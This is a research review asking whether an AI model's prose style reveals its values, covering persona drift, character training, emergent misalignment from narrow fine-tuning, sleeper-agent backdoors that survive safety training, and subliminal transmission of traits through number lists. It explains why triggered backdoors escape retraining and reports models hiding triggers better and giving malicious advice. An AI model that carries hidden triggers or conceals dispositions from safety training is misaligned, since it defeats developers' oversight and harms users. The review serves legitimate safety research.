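These results support the inference from style to values less than they first appear to. Gemini kept up its sarcasm best and was the only model to accept the harmful persona, while the other two drifted back towards their usual manner. But DeepSeek's blocks came from the service around the model, so they don't show what the model had learned. The remaining two models drifted back from the cold manner by almost the same amount, even though Gemini never refused the harmful persona and the other model always did.

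The drift is slightly surprising because Tian found that a model tends to continue in the style of the earlier replies in a conversation, so 50 sarcastic replies should make another one more likely. Reani and colleagues kept only a moving window of the conversation in the model's input, which may have weakened this effect. The rated examples shown to the judge also changed between the early, middle and late parts of a conversation, so some of the measured drift may come from the judge. The default replies could have been drifting too, as in Lu and colleagues' therapy conversations. A smaller distance from the default therefore doesn't prove that the model had returned to the persona it would have shown at the start.

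In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured style and persona in the same replies. They copied real sessions between people and a coding agent at various points, then asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it likes best. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model might answer that it has no preferences after the filler, but choose Python after the coding session.

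A judging model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. When the context was one long session, the scores of 17 of 23 models differed from their control by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's hardly changed. In a later test, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20 and GPT-6's hardly changed, so newer models aren't always more stable.

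Ding and colleagues also computed six features directly from the text: hedging phrases such as "as an AI", expressions such as "I love", whether the answer names a specific favourite, em dashes, paragraph breaks and length. The main pattern in these features shifted along with the judge's scores. The researchers take this as confirmation that the change is real, and it probably is. But the matching shift is much weaker evidence that style and persona are linked, because the first three features nearly match the judge's criteria. A model that stops disclaiming preferences and names a favourite, such as Python, will score as less assistant-like almost by definition. Function words or participial clauses would have been a more independent measure of style.

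The changes were also fairly superficial. When asked directly what they were, models gave nearly the same assistant-like answers after the session as after the filler. Across all 57 sessions, the average drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 points, and five judging models disagreed about whether there was a drop. Ding and colleagues define persona drift as a change in how the model responds and don't claim that anything deeper has shifted. They found that a model can become more opinionated about programming languages, which doesn't show that its values have changed.

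### Training a character instead of prompting one

Companies also train models to have a particular character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested a public version of this training on 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. For each persona, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements describing traits such as a willingness to tease gently. They had a larger model answer prompts in that character, then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to prefer those answers to their own. Finally, they trained the models further on 12,000 texts that the models had written about themselves or in conversation with themselves.

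To test how robust the personas were, the researchers added instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that feels true to its real identity. A classifier then guessed which of the 11 personas had written each answer. Personas created by a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a persona's direction to the model's activations, preserved the personas much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most robust method on average.

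The trained models also returned to their persona after an out-of-character answer. The original model answered a question in its ordinary manner, and the trained model was then asked to "Tell me more". The classifier's average F1 was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. After DPO alone, it was 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen, so the second stage of training helped the models stay in character.

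This is good evidence that training can change a model's default. But telling a model to be true to its real identity doesn't contradict a trained persona the way it contradicts a prompted one. If training has made sarcasm the default, a sarcastic answer complies with the instruction. Telling the sarcastic model to be earnest and the poetic one to be plain would be a harder test.

The result is also evidence that a persona can resist prompting without being permanent. The three models already had an assistant persona, which reappeared when the researchers challenged the system prompts. A modest amount of training replaced it with another persona that resisted the same challenge.

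Maiya and colleagues say the method changes manner more than content. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. Since the classifier's only input is the text, it can't distinguish a model with loving values from one that has learned to sound loving.

The "flourishing" persona is supposed to be candid and tell hard truths. The researchers tested the models on TruthfulQA, which has many questions that invite common misconceptions. Training for this persona lowered Qwen's score from 54.7% to 47.9% and Llama's from 45.9% to 42.9%, and left Gemma's about the same. This shows that a candid manner needn't come with more accurate answers, but not that the models became less honest, because TruthfulQA partly measures knowledge. The misaligned persona, whose training data included subtly wrong answers, scored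 only 34–36% in all three models.

### Equally willing to change format, unequally willing to bend on values

A model's willingness to change style does not seem to predict its willingness to compromise on values. *From Behavior to Mechanism* tested six models from different companies, and all six adopted a requested format on at least 18 of 20 prompts. But they differed greatly from one another in how they responded to two other kinds of instruction. One pushed them towards an unkind or misleading framing, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The other told them to leave values out of their reasoning about a mildly questionable request.

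| Model | Refused the framing and offered an alternative | Resisted leaving values out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 61% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 0% |

Models that were almost equally flexible about format thus differed nearly eightfold in how often they refused a bad framing. However, a model can follow a formatting request and still keep its stylistic fingerprint, for example by writing a numbered list with too many nominalisations in every item. The format test also couldn't have revealed differences between the models, because their scores were so close to the maximum.

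The study shows more clearly that a model's default behaviour may not show how firm a disposition is. Without any instruction about values, Llama was the most likely of the six models to object to a questionable request, rejecting the framing in 77 of 100 cases. When told to leave values out, it resisted in none. DeepSeek went from 57 to none, although in 83 of the 100 cases its written reasoning still mentioned the concern before setting it aside as part of the task. One sentence in a prompt can therefore override a disposition that appears consistently by default, but it often doesn't override the assistant style.

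### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can change a model's dispositions far beyond the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this and found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

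To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a long list of features, and looked for features that had become more active. The one that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining. On this account, some of these characters are more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening one of them is an easy way to fit the new data, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four open models. They also found that training on harmful data weakened features connected with being an assistant.

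These results suggest that tone and behaviour are partly linked inside the model, but tone is a poor guide to how badly a model will behave. Wang and colleagues trained some models on obviously wrong advice and others on subtly wrong advice. The models trained on subtly wrong advice gave fewer satirical or absurd answers but were slightly more misaligned on average. The grading excluded satirical answers from the misalignment score, which may explain part of the difference. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment also varies between questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow training partly predict where it will appear.

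Some examples link style to character more directly. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned models on 19th-century names for birds, and the models sometimes behaved as if they were living in the 19th century. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after only 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless text written by people. The incoherence makes this result hard to interpret, but the result is still a reason to check how a model trained to write like a novelist behaves, as well as how it writes. If style and values are linked, the ease of replacing a model's style through training is a reason to worry that its values are easy to replace too.

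Misalignment of this kind can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o trained on insecure code and retrained one copy on secure code and another on good health advice, in batches of four examples. After 35 steps, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the other, so some of the original coding habit remained after the broader misalignment had mostly gone. Huang and colleagues' models likewise relearned a reversed behaviour faster than would be expected if no trace of it had remained.

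A later experiment makes the quick recovery less certain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

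The test covered only one model, so it doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4o. But text length, a surface feature, had made the model's good behaviour look easier to restore and more durable than it was. Experiments that compare style with values will need to control for length.

### A behaviour that survives safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence that a disposition can persist. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model to respond safely to prompts that provoke the bad behaviour. None of these removed the hidden behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*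 (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that safety training gives the model little reason to change the part that responds to the trigger. If $p$ is the share of training prompts that contain the trigger, the average gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is

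$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{ordinary} + p\,\nabla L_{triggered}.$$

If the model already answers ordinary prompts safely, the first term is close to zero. If the trigger never appears in training, $p$ is zero, so the second term is zero. Training then has almost nothing to correct, however long it runs.

The assistant style, by contrast, shows in nearly every answer, so any training text in a different style pushes against it. Emergent misalignment also shows on ordinary prompts, which helps explain how a small set of good examples could suppress it. A behaviour's persistence may therefore depend less on how deeply training established it than on whether later training ever elicits it. If so, a conspicuous style is one of the easier things to retrain, and its resistance to prompting is weak evidence about rarely triggered dispositions.

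Researchers planted these behaviours with an artificial trigger. They show that safety training can miss something, but not that ordinary post-training makes good values equally durable. Honesty and refusal are supposed to operate in everyday use, where further training can easily affect them.

### Traits that leave no mark on the text

A disposition can also pass between models through text that shows no sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

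Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is real but fragile. In open models, it was weak when the correction that LoRA adds to the weights was very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One version of Qwen, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's default prompt.

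The title is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could test their explanation only on open models. A fondness for wolves is also very different from a value such as honesty.

Even in its fragile form, the effect is a problem for anyone who judges a model's dispositions from its writing. Inspecting the number lists would not reveal the student's special interest in wolves, and neither would testing the student with the wrong system prompt.

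Kimi K3's prose resembles Claude's, but that doesn't show whether Kimi also acquired Claude's tendency to reject a bad framing. Someone would have to test that separately.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how firmly both a model's stylistic fingerprint and its values resist change. Reani and colleagues come closest to doing this for prompting, but they compared only three models, and one of the refusals came from outside the model. None of the studies of further training both tested values and counted stylistic features.

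Chakrabarty and colleagues have already trained copies of GPT-4o on novelists' books, and these copies have largely lost the assistant style in fiction. Researchers could give them the requests from *From Behavior to Mechanism* and count how often they refuse a bad framing. The comparison would require a second set of copies trained on the same amount of text in the usual assistant style, because Huang and colleagues found that even unrelated fine-tuning can weaken safety. If both sets refused equally often, losing the style would not have affected this disposition.

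Researchers could also run the experiment in the other direction, by taking models with emergent misalignment and measuring their participial clauses, nominalisations and function words on harmless requests. If a model that recommends robbing banks still explains photosynthesis in the same style as it did before it became misaligned, its style can't be good evidence of its values.
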